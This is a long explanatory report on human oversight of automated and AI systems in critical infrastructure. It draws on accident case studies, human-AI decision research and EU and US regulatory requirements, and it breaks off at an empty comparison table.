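A French high-speed line had a safer version of the same product. Its developers moved temporary speed limits into memory that survives a restart, because otherwise track maintenance staff would have had to verify them after every restart. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change in Wales, but left the weakness in place because it considered the change unnecessary when signallers were already checking the limits.

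After the incident, staff at first re-entered every limit by hand after a restart and sent a test train over the line. They later replaced this with a second restart, a check against a separate data logger, and a daily check that trains were receiving the limits. RAIB also recommended a technical fix that would not depend on signallers. The rail regulator recorded that recommendation as closed in March 2024, more than six years after the incident, in a letter also titled *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024).

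### A possible case from 2025

An island-wide blackout in Curaçao on 27 August 2025 may also have involved an automated step that nobody saw. Curaçao Chronicle's *Report Reveals Chain of Events Behind Curaçao's August 2025 Blackout* summarises a review that the island's regulator commissioned from the engineering firm Laborelec. After a sudden change in wind power, one generating unit reached its temperature limits and automatically cut its output five times in succession. The operator switched the unit to a mode that holds output constant. This also switched it to a constant power factor, a setting that ties its voltage support to its output instead of to what the grid needs.

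Laborelec called the operator's decision understandable, and found that the operating mode, control logic and voltage management all played major roles in the blackout. The operator made one change, and the control logic then made another. The blackout belongs with the other three accidents only if the operator did not know that the second change would follow.

### What the cases have in common

In Ohio, people took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. An operator who hears no alarm can't tell a sound grid from a failed alarm program unless the program regularly signals that it is running. Such a signal also has to cover the right component. The Welsh system tested two of its data links every half second and would have raised an alarm if either had failed. Both links were working, but the part of the program between them had stopped, and nothing monitored that part.

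All three control rooms also had displays that did not show the actual state. The light at Three Mile Island showed only that a command had been sent. The green flags in Wales and the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts were old values, and MISO's model included a transmission line that was no longer carrying power. An agent's log entry naming the grid model it loaded may likewise record only the command to load that model.

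Strictly, only the Welsh signallers had no independent check. The crew at Three Mile Island had a thermometer on the pipe below the relief valve. Under one procedure, a reading of 93°C meant an open valve, and the temperature reached 141°C. However, a leaking valve had kept that pipe at about 92°C for some time, so the crew was used to high readings, and the shift supervisor attributed the rest to heat left over from the relief valve's brief opening. FirstEnergy's operators had telephone calls from people with working instruments, but they too had a reason to explain the evidence away.

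In every case, outsiders or newcomers helped correct the mistaken view of the situation. Neighbouring utilities telephoned FirstEnergy, a train driver alerted the Welsh signallers, and the question about the block valve may have come from a manufacturer's representative who was not in the control room. These people had not spent hours forming their views from the faulty display. An organisation that wants a second reviewer for automated studies therefore has some reason to choose someone who has not already read the summary.

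### Would better information have prevented the accidents?

In the Welsh case, the clearest example, a correct display would almost certainly have kept the trains waiting. The signallers' procedure did not allow them to resume service if a limit was missing, checking took only a glance, and they had no motive to ignore a warning.

At Three Mile Island, the operators would probably have closed the block valve sooner if they had known that water was pouring out, since closing it was easy and they had no reason to leave it open. The President's Commission judged that closing it sooner would by itself have reduced the accident to a minor inconvenience for the company. But the operators might still have mismanaged the emergency pumps. After they closed the valve, they waited almost another hour before restoring a strong flow of water, although radiation readings were rising and much of the core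 was uncovered.

Ohio is the least certain case. With working alarms, FirstEnergy would have known of the first major line failure at 15:05. Under the rules, it would then have had 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could survive another loss. By about 15:46, the only remedy left was to cut off 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. Well-informed operators would therefore have had perhaps 40 minutes to act. They would have needed to work out how serious the situation was, but FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis. It ran none after the Eastlake 5 generating unit shut down at 13:31, when FirstEnergy's alarms were still working. Operators would also have had to black out part of a city based on a calculation, which few would do readily.

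Some people also had the relevant facts but failed to use them. FirstEnergy's IT staff received automatic messages about both server failures and worked on the problem, but did not tell the control room. After restarting the main server, they saw that all its programs were running and did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through. In Wales, the rules required drivers to read weekly notices of temporary speed limits and report any that did not appear in the cab, but three drivers reported nothing. RAIB suggests that reliance on the cab display may override what drivers remember from the notices, which fits the experiments on automation bias.

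Operators can miss an indicator even when it is correct. Three Mile Island's control panel also had lights for two valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators. The lights correctly showed that both valves were closed, when they should have been open. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They took eight minutes to discover the closed valves, in a room where more than 100 alarms had gone off. Better instruments would not have shortened this delay, although it made no significant difference to the damage.

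Later that morning, radiation levels convinced the station manager that some fuel had failed, but he testified that he had not really believed the core had been uncovered to any great extent. He had the evidence but lacked an understanding of the plant's condition that would make sense of it. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, and an accurate indicator light would have solved only part of it.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) goes further and does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, only the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. This is useful because someone decided to run a control room without an alarm for failed alarms. But it can mislead a manager into concluding that operators just needed to be more alert. In Wales, alert signallers who followed their procedure exactly would have reached the same wrong conclusion.

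### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports cover failures, so they cannot show how often people catch one. The Welsh computer restarted at least 65 times between its introduction in 2011 and the incident, based on the rate RAIB gives, and RAIB describes only one occasion when the limits were lost. RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, said that much of the experience with the new signalling had been positive. The President's Commission stressed that it had studied one accident at one plant. One of its members, Thomas Pigford, pointed out that US commercial reactors had by then run for 480 reactor-years without an identifiable effect on the public's physical health.

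Successful interventions are usually recorded in much less detail. In September 1977, the same type of relief valve stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse. Its operators also interfered with the emergency pumps, but they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and there were no serious consequences. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other utilities what operators should do in that situation. An engineer at the manufacturer asked for clear instructions 13 months before Three Mile Island, but none went out. The Davis-Besse crew had more time because of luck and low power, but their response shows that operators can notice a stuck valve, which the 1979 accident alone would not show.

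Hindsight also distorts the record. An investigator knows which of 100 alarms mattered and can connect it to the damage, but the operators had to find it among the others. An investigator who concludes that an accident would have been minor if someone had closed a valve is probably right about the engineering, but that is little evidence of how likely a typical crew was to think of closing it.

Reports also depend on what data survives. While restoring service in Wales, staff deleted the database and let the system overwrite its logs, because such data had not been useful before. The manufacturer had to build a replica of the system and work out from its code how it behaved. RAIB could therefore call database corruption only the "probable" trigger, though it was certain that one fault could disable both the reloading and the display.

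Accident reports also undercount silent defects that harm nobody, because these are usually not investigated, and this can make the picture too optimistic. Three trains crossed the affected line before the fourth driver complained. If that driver had said nothing, the limits might have stayed missing until a later restart or until someone tried to change one. Such defects are probably even harder to notice in planning work, where customers may pay for an unnecessarily large power line for decades without anyone opening an inquiry.

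## Does adding a human reviewer make decisions better?

The accidents show that trained people can accept an automated error, but they don't show whether the same systems would have done better without those people. Experiments can test this. On average, a person and an AI together make better decisions than the person alone, but worse decisions than the better of the two working alone. Reviewers can still reduce harm, mainly when they know something the software doesn't or when a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary rejection.

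### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made entirely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all 41 assume people can tell good algorithmic output from bad, and that most evidence suggests they can't.

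An agency can satisfy the first kind of policy by having an official approve everything. Giving officials discretion helps only if they use it well. London police officers working with live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in the United States often err the other way by overriding recommendations to release defendants, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Under policies that call for meaningful involvement, reviewers should generally be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. But judges could already disagree, and in experiments Green cites, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

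Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight makes a poor tool look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, since a tool that is not allowed to change any decision has no purpose. If officials trust an algorithm only because staff will often override it, they should improve it or stop using it.

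Green would make agencies justify both the tool and its oversight in advance. An agency would explain in a report why the algorithm suits the decision, given how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. It would also need evidence that people can oversee the tool, from experiments with laypeople and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the tool. A grid operator using this approach would test whether its engineers can find faults in an agent's connection studies before counting their signatures as a safeguard.

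Most of Green's evidence comes from policing, courts and welfare, where reviewers have little chance to test a prediction. A judge can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, whereas an engineer can rerun a power-flow calculation. Reviewers also differ in how well they perform. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that some judges outperform the algorithm. The weaker judges are much more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that people cannot oversee algorithms, but an agency needs to test how well its own reviewers do it.

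### Blame for the nearest person

Green also argues that oversight policies move blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. Elish (2019) describes the same problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

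One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots without the usual protection against a stall. One pilot wrongly raised the nose. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading, and it returned whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

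Certification rules added to the problem because they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these rules, when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. The engineer who signs the solar farm's report could be in a similar position. If each solver ran as specified and the agent completed its list of studies, an inquiry might find fault only with the engineer's decision to sign.

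Elish accepts that operators do make mistakes, and notes that they aren't always blamed. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer, probably in part because investigators had months to find the cause before the public learned of the story. Moral crumple zones are more likely after a dramatic accident, when the operator is visible and the cause is still unclear.

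### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on accuracy. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

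Combinations beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. Against the better of the two alone, they did worse:

| Experiments | Combination against the better of person or AI alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an engineer does when approving a report. Two tasks from one of the experiments show that it matters how good the person is compared with the AI. The AI was 73% accurate at both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so accepting all its answers would have been more accurate. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that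 people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, an engineer who could not have done the connection study is poorly placed to decide when to overrule the agent.

The average hides large differences between experiments, and most of the systems were older than today's generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears in the experiments from 2022 and 2023, but it reappears in newer work. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Results were better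 when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though other features of those experiments may explain this.

Two studies from 2026 looked at how much people could add if someone knew when to trust their answers over the AI's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Using confidence ratings to choose between their answers raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%.

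In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to oversight, such as judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and the AI on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy, but none of the methods for choosing between their answers came close on average. When people saw three candidate answers from the AI, their accuracy on the items the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The raters were online workers, not specialists, and Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models find hard, so these figures don't transfer directly to a planning office.

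People can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people detected lies with only 76% accuracy when advised by a model that was 90% accurate.

How people work with an AI may matter as much as how capable the model is. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and then in conversation with an AI. Conversation with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, raised their accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In a second data set, people who received one-way advice with explanations did worse than people without advice on every question the AI got wrong. The two data sets used different tasks, so the conversation may not explain the whole difference. An engineer who only reads an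 agent's finished report is getting something like one-way advice, while one who questions the agent's assumptions and has it rerun a case is closer to having a conversation.

Other results sound more favourable because they compare reviewers who have AI help with reviewers who don't. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings against people who had not responded to a claim, reviewers with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and over 25% faster than those without one. This is a good reason to give reviewers an AI assistant, but it doesn't show that adding a reviewer improves an AI's decisions.

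### What a person can add

Most of these experiments score answers against a known correct one, which leaves out other reasons for human review, such as responsibility. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise their own judgement. In their view, someone who fails to look at available evidence is negligent, and someone who sees contrary evidence but still defers to the machine has given up that judgement. By this reasoning, a landowner refused planning permission is owed a decision by an official who has considered the case rather than just signed it off, even if software would have reached the same answer. Some laws also require this.

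People may also know things that are missing from the data. An engineer might have heard that morning that a transformer listed as available is awaiting repair. MISO's software lacked this kind of information in 2003, when it counted a failed line as in service. Santoro's opinion article *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* replies that if cues are regular enough to guide people, developers should build them into the model. This would work for transformer repairs if someone kept an up-to-date list, but it is harder for facts that nobody expected to matter.

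Some decisions also have no correct answer for software to find. Planners must weigh a cheaper power line against its effect on a village, or a slightly larger overload against a simpler switching plan. An algorithm can weigh such aims, but someone has to choose the weights, and an official may need to depart from them in an unusual case.

It is less certain that people do better than the system in conditions it was never built for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* notes that this is a standard argument for oversight. But *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues that used examples unlike the AI's training data, in which people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks. The Air France pilots also faced a situation outside the autopilot's limits, and they had only minutes to understand it. A planner who has days and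 can consult colleagues probably has a better chance, as long as something in the report shows that the case is unusual.

### Is it worth approving the work of a very reliable system?

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) say that nobody should use an algorithmic tool for a high-stakes or safety-critical decision unless it is significantly better than a human in the relevant domain or part of it. The tool should make considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. This condition applies separately to each part of a decision that an organisation automates. They allow exceptions only in special circumstances, and then only with great care.

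They reason that complacency is dangerous while a tool still makes a fair number of mistakes, but hardly matters once the tool is nearly perfect. The main exception is a plainly imperfect tool that offers information people lack, because its users stay alert and keep making the decision themselves. This exception may not hold, since people in the 1993 flight experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues also became worse at monitoring automation that was consistently poor.

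Zerilli and colleagues also recommend limiting what a tool may decide. They praise a system designed for New Zealand's accident insurer that can accept simple claims but cannot decline any, and passes the rest to staff. Wrongly accepting a claim costs some money. For a grid connection, the dangerous mistake is a wrong approval, so the equivalent tool could send an application back for more work but could not approve it.

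If a tool meets the condition, the 2024 meta-analysis suggests that giving a person the final say will, on average, make its decisions less accurate. Having a person approve each decision then looks wasteful. Green accepts that too much human involvement could lower quality where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. Santoro would put the effort into design before deployment, because late intervention is often slow and inconsistent.

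The main reply is that "better than human" refers to the number of errors, while a critical system has to limit harm. A tool that makes half as many mistakes as an engineer is no improvement if each mistake does ten times the damage. Software can also repeat the same mistake in every case it handles. An agent with the wrong rule for ERCOT's network model cutoff date will put every plant due on 1 July in the wrong year, whereas an engineer who misreads the date may misplace one plant.

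This reply justifies spending money on protection against rare failures, but people are particularly likely to miss rare errors. Routine approval is worthwhile only if reviewers catch enough of these errors, and some of the money might do more good spent on automated checks.

### A test for a particular review

An organisation can test its own review by comparing expected harm with and without the reviewer. Let e be the chance that a study is flawed, and f the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects a flawed one. Let w be the chance that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes a sound one. H is the harm from approving a flawed study, W the harm from a wrong override, and D the cost of the review itself, including delay. Without a reviewer, the expected harm per study is eH. With one, it is

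e(1 − f)H + (1 − e)wW + D.

The first term is the harm from missed errors. The reviewer therefore lowers expected harm if

efH > (1 − e)wW + D.

Suppose that each review of a connection study costs $5,000, and that reviewers wrongly reject 3% of sound studies, which costs $100,000 each time. If 2% of studies are flawed and each flawed approval costs $5 million, review is worthwhile if it catches more than about 8% of the flawed studies. If better software cuts the share of flawed studies to 0.2%, reviewers must catch about 80% of them, which few are likely to manage. But if each of those rarer failures costs $50 million, the required share falls back to about 8%. These figures are invented, but they show that either side of the argument about reliable systems can be right, depending on the cost of a flawed approval (H).

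The same formula can be applied to the results from Shi and colleagues, although their tasks were not grid studies. Groups without assistance would have corrected the AI on 12.7% of items and replaced a correct answer on 15.5%. Leaving aside the time and effort of review, letting them overrule the AI would reduce harm only if a missed error did at least 1.2 times as much harm as a wrong override. Assisting groups by showing them candidate answers reduced wrong overrides to about 11% of items but also reduced corrections to about 7%, which raises the ratio to 1.5.

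In planning, a wrong rejection usually means delay and another study, so W is often small compared with H. In a control room, delay itself can cause the harm. If an operator needs 20 minutes to check a switching plan and the line will overload in 15, D may be as large as the harm the check is meant to prevent. For a protection relay, only a review of its settings in advance can pass the test.

The number of overrides is a poor substitute for measuring f and w. Some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if reviewers agree with the software too often, but reviewers can also be wrong when they disagree. If 20 of 1,000 studies are flawed and engineers reject 50, they may have caught all 20 or none. To find out, someone has to determine independently which studies were sound.

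The formula also assumes that e stays the same when an organisation adds a reviewer. Developers may test an agent less thoroughly if they expect an engineer to catch its mistakes, which is the false security that Green warns about. If that raises the share of flawed studies from 2% to 3% and the reviewer catches 30% of them, 2.1% of all studies are still flawed after review, slightly more than the 2% with no reviewer and the original testing.

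## What do laws and regulators require of human reviewers?

Laws in the EU and the United States often require a competent person to oversee an automated system, but they specify little about what that person must look at. US standards for grid control rooms, which predate today's AI agents, set the most specific requirements for showing a person whether an intermediate result is sound. Neither these standards nor the main EU rules require an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

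### Which infrastructure software the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals describe these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure.

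An AI tool that monitors transformers for dangerous overheating would probably fit this description. An agent that runs connection studies probably would not, because its reports guide investments years before the equipment operates. GridOptions, the tool that proposes switching plans at TenneT, is harder to classify because its plans prevent overloads, but an operator checks them and does the switching. Even for a listed use, Article 6(3) lets the supplier treat its software as not high-risk if it only prepares material for a person's assessment and poses no significant risk. The supplier makes that judgement itself and must document it.

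Annex III leaves out railways and aviation, which have their own EU safety laws. The Act's oversight articles do not apply directly to AI in products covered by those laws, but the EU must take the articles into account when it writes new technical rules for either sector.

The high-risk duties have not started yet. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including electricity, gas, heating, water and road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

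Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private utility that installs an AI tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet these duties.

### What an overseer must be able to see

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

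None of this expressly gives the overseer a right to see intermediate results. Suppose a connection-study agent did count as high-risk, and it put a solar farm into the wrong year's network model. The engineer could argue that nobody can watch for anomalies without knowing which model the agent loaded. The provider could reply that it explained the cutoff date in the manual, warned there that the agent sometimes misapplies it, and left the engineer free to reject the report. Article 14 allows both arguments, and no authority has had to choose between them because the duty does not apply yet.

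Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known limitations and oversight measures. These instructions describe how the system generally behaves, so an engineer can't learn from them which assumptions the system made in a particular study.

That information would have to come from the logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. How the provider designs the log largely determines whether the choice of a network model counts as such an event. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified it, and as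 a rule two people must verify each match separately. The Act does not extend this requirement to record what a system used and who checked it to infrastructure.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. If connecting a plant took as long in Europe as it does in Texas, an operator that kept its logs for only six months would delete them before anyone could compare the study with the working plant. The operator would have met the stated minimum, though an authority might decide that the system's purpose required a longer period.

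The Act also requires public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, and it gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. Neither safeguard applies to the infrastructure uses in Annex III. Providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance. They must test their systems against metrics they have set beforehand, but no article expressly requires them to test whether overseers catch the systems' errors.

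### A duty to make people aware of automation bias

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), this appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. The Act defines automation bias only briefly, and its recitals do not explain how people should guard against it.

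In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament warned that keeping a person in the loop is not feasible in every case, and that people who rely on AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. It concluded that high-risk systems need safety by design as well as meaningful oversight based on training. The final Act omits most of this reasoning, although the psychological research supports it.

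Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should have it. Automation bias occurs where people use the system, and its causes include motivation and the organisation of work as well as software design. The deployer controls most of these causes, but only the provider has to enable awareness, because EU product safety law traditionally places duties on whoever makes the product. Shifting a significant part of oversight to deployers was discussed during the legislative process, but the final text of Article 14 does not reflect this.

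For example, a provider might put a warning about automation bias on the approval screen of a grid-planning agent, and the utility might give each engineer 40 reports a day to review. The provider has arguably done what Article 14 requires, and the utility can point to trained staff with the authority to reject a report. A regulator could still object that the engineers lack the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, but it would have to decide what that phrase means in a planning office.

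The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, an authority usually has to know what the right decision would have been, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this will often be difficult or impossible. It is easier for grid studies than for most decisions about people, because an inspector can rerun a power flow with the correct network model. But the inspector would still find it hard to show whether the engineer missed the error because of automation bias, lack of time or lack of knowledge.

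Even full compliance might achieve little, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about automation bias did not reduce their errors of omission. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate automation bias itself as a risk instead of only requiring awareness of it. They propose that the technical standards now being drafted for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. The requirements could then improve with the evidence, but companies would be less certain about what they have to do.

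### Real involvement or a token gesture

EU data protection law addresses human involvement in decisions more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions only under limited exceptions, for example if the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises it. A decision still counts as solely automated if a human reviewer's involvement is not meaningful, so the organisation needs one of these exceptions.

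This could matter to a homeowner if a planning office refuses their application for an extension based on a software recommendation. It would not help a company developing a solar farm, because the GDPR protects only individuals.

European data protection authorities have said in joint guidelines that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), sets out what this could mean in practice. It deals with intermediate steps more directly than the AI Act does, though it is not binding and AP says it is not a checklist.

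AP considers human involvement less meaningful if the person checks only the output, especially if it is unclear how the software arrived at it. By then, the software has in effect made the decision. AP does not rule out end-only review, because a thorough analysis before the decision becomes final can still be meaningful. It also describes a form of staged review in which people check the software's input, then its contribution to particular parts of the decision, and then the final output. AP suggests that different people could carry out these checks.

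The paper's questions for organisations include whether reviewers can access the data the algorithm used, correct it, and make the decision without the algorithm. A planning officer reviewing the refusal of the homeowner's application would therefore need more than a score or a recommendation. If the refusal depended on a conservation boundary that software had traced from an old map, the officer should at least be able to open the map and correct the boundary.

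AP also notes that a reviewer who does not understand the algorithm would essentially have to redo the whole process to weigh its result. Where nobody can master both the subject and the software, it recommends a team that combines the two. Algorithms can use thousands of data points, and a reviewer who receives all of them may find it harder to reach a sound decision. For reviewers to exercise their right to consider everything relevant, someone must therefore select what they see, and a poor selection can hide an error as effectively as a summary can.

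In some cases the law treats an intermediate result as the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to sign a contract. Otherwise the agency could have said it made no decision, and the lender, which did decide, could not have explained the score. If a planning office buys a risk score from an outside company and its officers nearly always follow it, that score might also count as a decision.

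The EDPS sets a more demanding standard in its 2025 briefing, but says it is not interpreting the law. It calls oversight meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Reviews that never improve a decision would not meet these definitions, though they might satisfy Article 22 if the official reads the whole file and has the power to change the result.

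As an example of oversight without authority, the EDPS cites the algorithm that England's exams regulator used in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group took part, but it had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm, and seeing every calculation would not have given it that power.

### What US standards require in grid control rooms

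NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for the companies that run the US transmission grid. They regulate control room staff and, in a few places, specify what those staff must be able to see.

The standard PER-003 requires companies to staff real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam. Another standard, PER-005, requires companies to list the tasks that affect real-time reliability, train operators for them, and verify at least once that each operator can perform each assigned task. If a company adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that its operators can perform it. Reviewing an AI tool's switching plans could count as a new task, but each company draws up its own list. A company that leaves this task off may never check whether its operators can recognise a bad plan.

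TOP-010, a standard on real-time monitoring and analysis, comes closest to a right to see intermediate results. Transmission operators must have criteria for judging the quality of their real-time data and grid analysis, and must indicate that quality to the operator on duty. They must also have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails. FirstEnergy's operators had no such warning in 2003. Under this rule, the operator should be able to tell when the state estimator's results are unreliable without having to inspect its equations.

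The company writes its own quality criteria, and poor ones could miss a plausible but wrong result. TOP-010 also covers only real-time work, so it would not apply to a plan that software prepared the evening before or to a connection study.

FAC-002, the standard for studies of new connections, requires planners to examine how a new facility affects reliability. The study must cover, among other things, its assumptions and the alternatives considered. If an agent ran the study of a large solar farm, the choice of network model would be one of those assumptions. But the standard does not specify who must review the study or what the reviewer must examine. The planning engineer doesn't need an operator's certificate either, because PER-003, the certification standard, covers only real-time positions.

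Another standard, MOD-033, requires planners to compare their model of the existing grid with the grid's actual behaviour at least every two years. The comparison can expose a poor model but would not reveal that an agent had picked the wrong future year.

None of these standards was written for AI agents. In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations, but it is guidance and creates no duties. It also came out before the planning agents that RTE and others have since described. A US utility that gives an agent part of an operator's work therefore has to apply rules about certificates, tasks and data quality that do not mention this situation.

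### What US regulators have started to ask

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, found AI tools in use during its 2026 cybersecurity audits, and its staff published the lessons on 13 October. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that companies increasingly embed AI tools in the protected networks where they run the grid. The companies generally controlled these tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access to critical systems and sensitive information.

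The auditors applied CIP-004, which covers who may have access and when a company must revoke it. Access matters for oversight because an agent that can change a shared network model without permission can undermine every later study. But a company can pass such an audit even if its engineers approve the agent's reports without reading them. The audits covered only a few companies, and FERC does not publish them individually, so the findings do not show how common any practice is.

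Updates to AI tools are a further difficulty. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* reads the audit lessons as a warning that systems had gained capabilities that earlier reviews had not assessed, and asks which updates should reopen an access approval. For example, a utility might approve an assistant that can only read grid data, and a later version might be able to start simulations or edit files. The same question applies to human review, because an engineer who learned to check the first version's results may not know what can go wrong in the next.

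*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry on 17 September 2026 into AI at gas, water and electric utilities. The commission said that the extent of AI use in the state's utilities "remains unclear", and its first step is to collect information. Utilities must file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose the policies and procedures that govern them, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks.

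Utilities in New York must report their AI use twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, around mid-November.

New York's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings, so it covers many planning tools that the EU's Annex III probably leaves out. According to Utility Dive, regulators pointed to GridCARE, a system that National Grid uses to free up connection capacity for large customers. The commission would learn from an inventory that such a tool exists, but it would learn whether anyone checks the tool's assumptions only if the utility's procedures cover this or the commission asks.

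Arizona has taken a softer approach. In *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026), the Arizona Corporation Commission asks electricity, gas and larger water companies how they use AI, including in planning, forecasting and storm response. It opened the inquiry in March and planned a workshop before the end of the year. Its announcement focuses on efficiency and reliability and does not mention human review.

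### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who must review | What they must be able to see | How effectiveness is tested |
|---|---|---|---|
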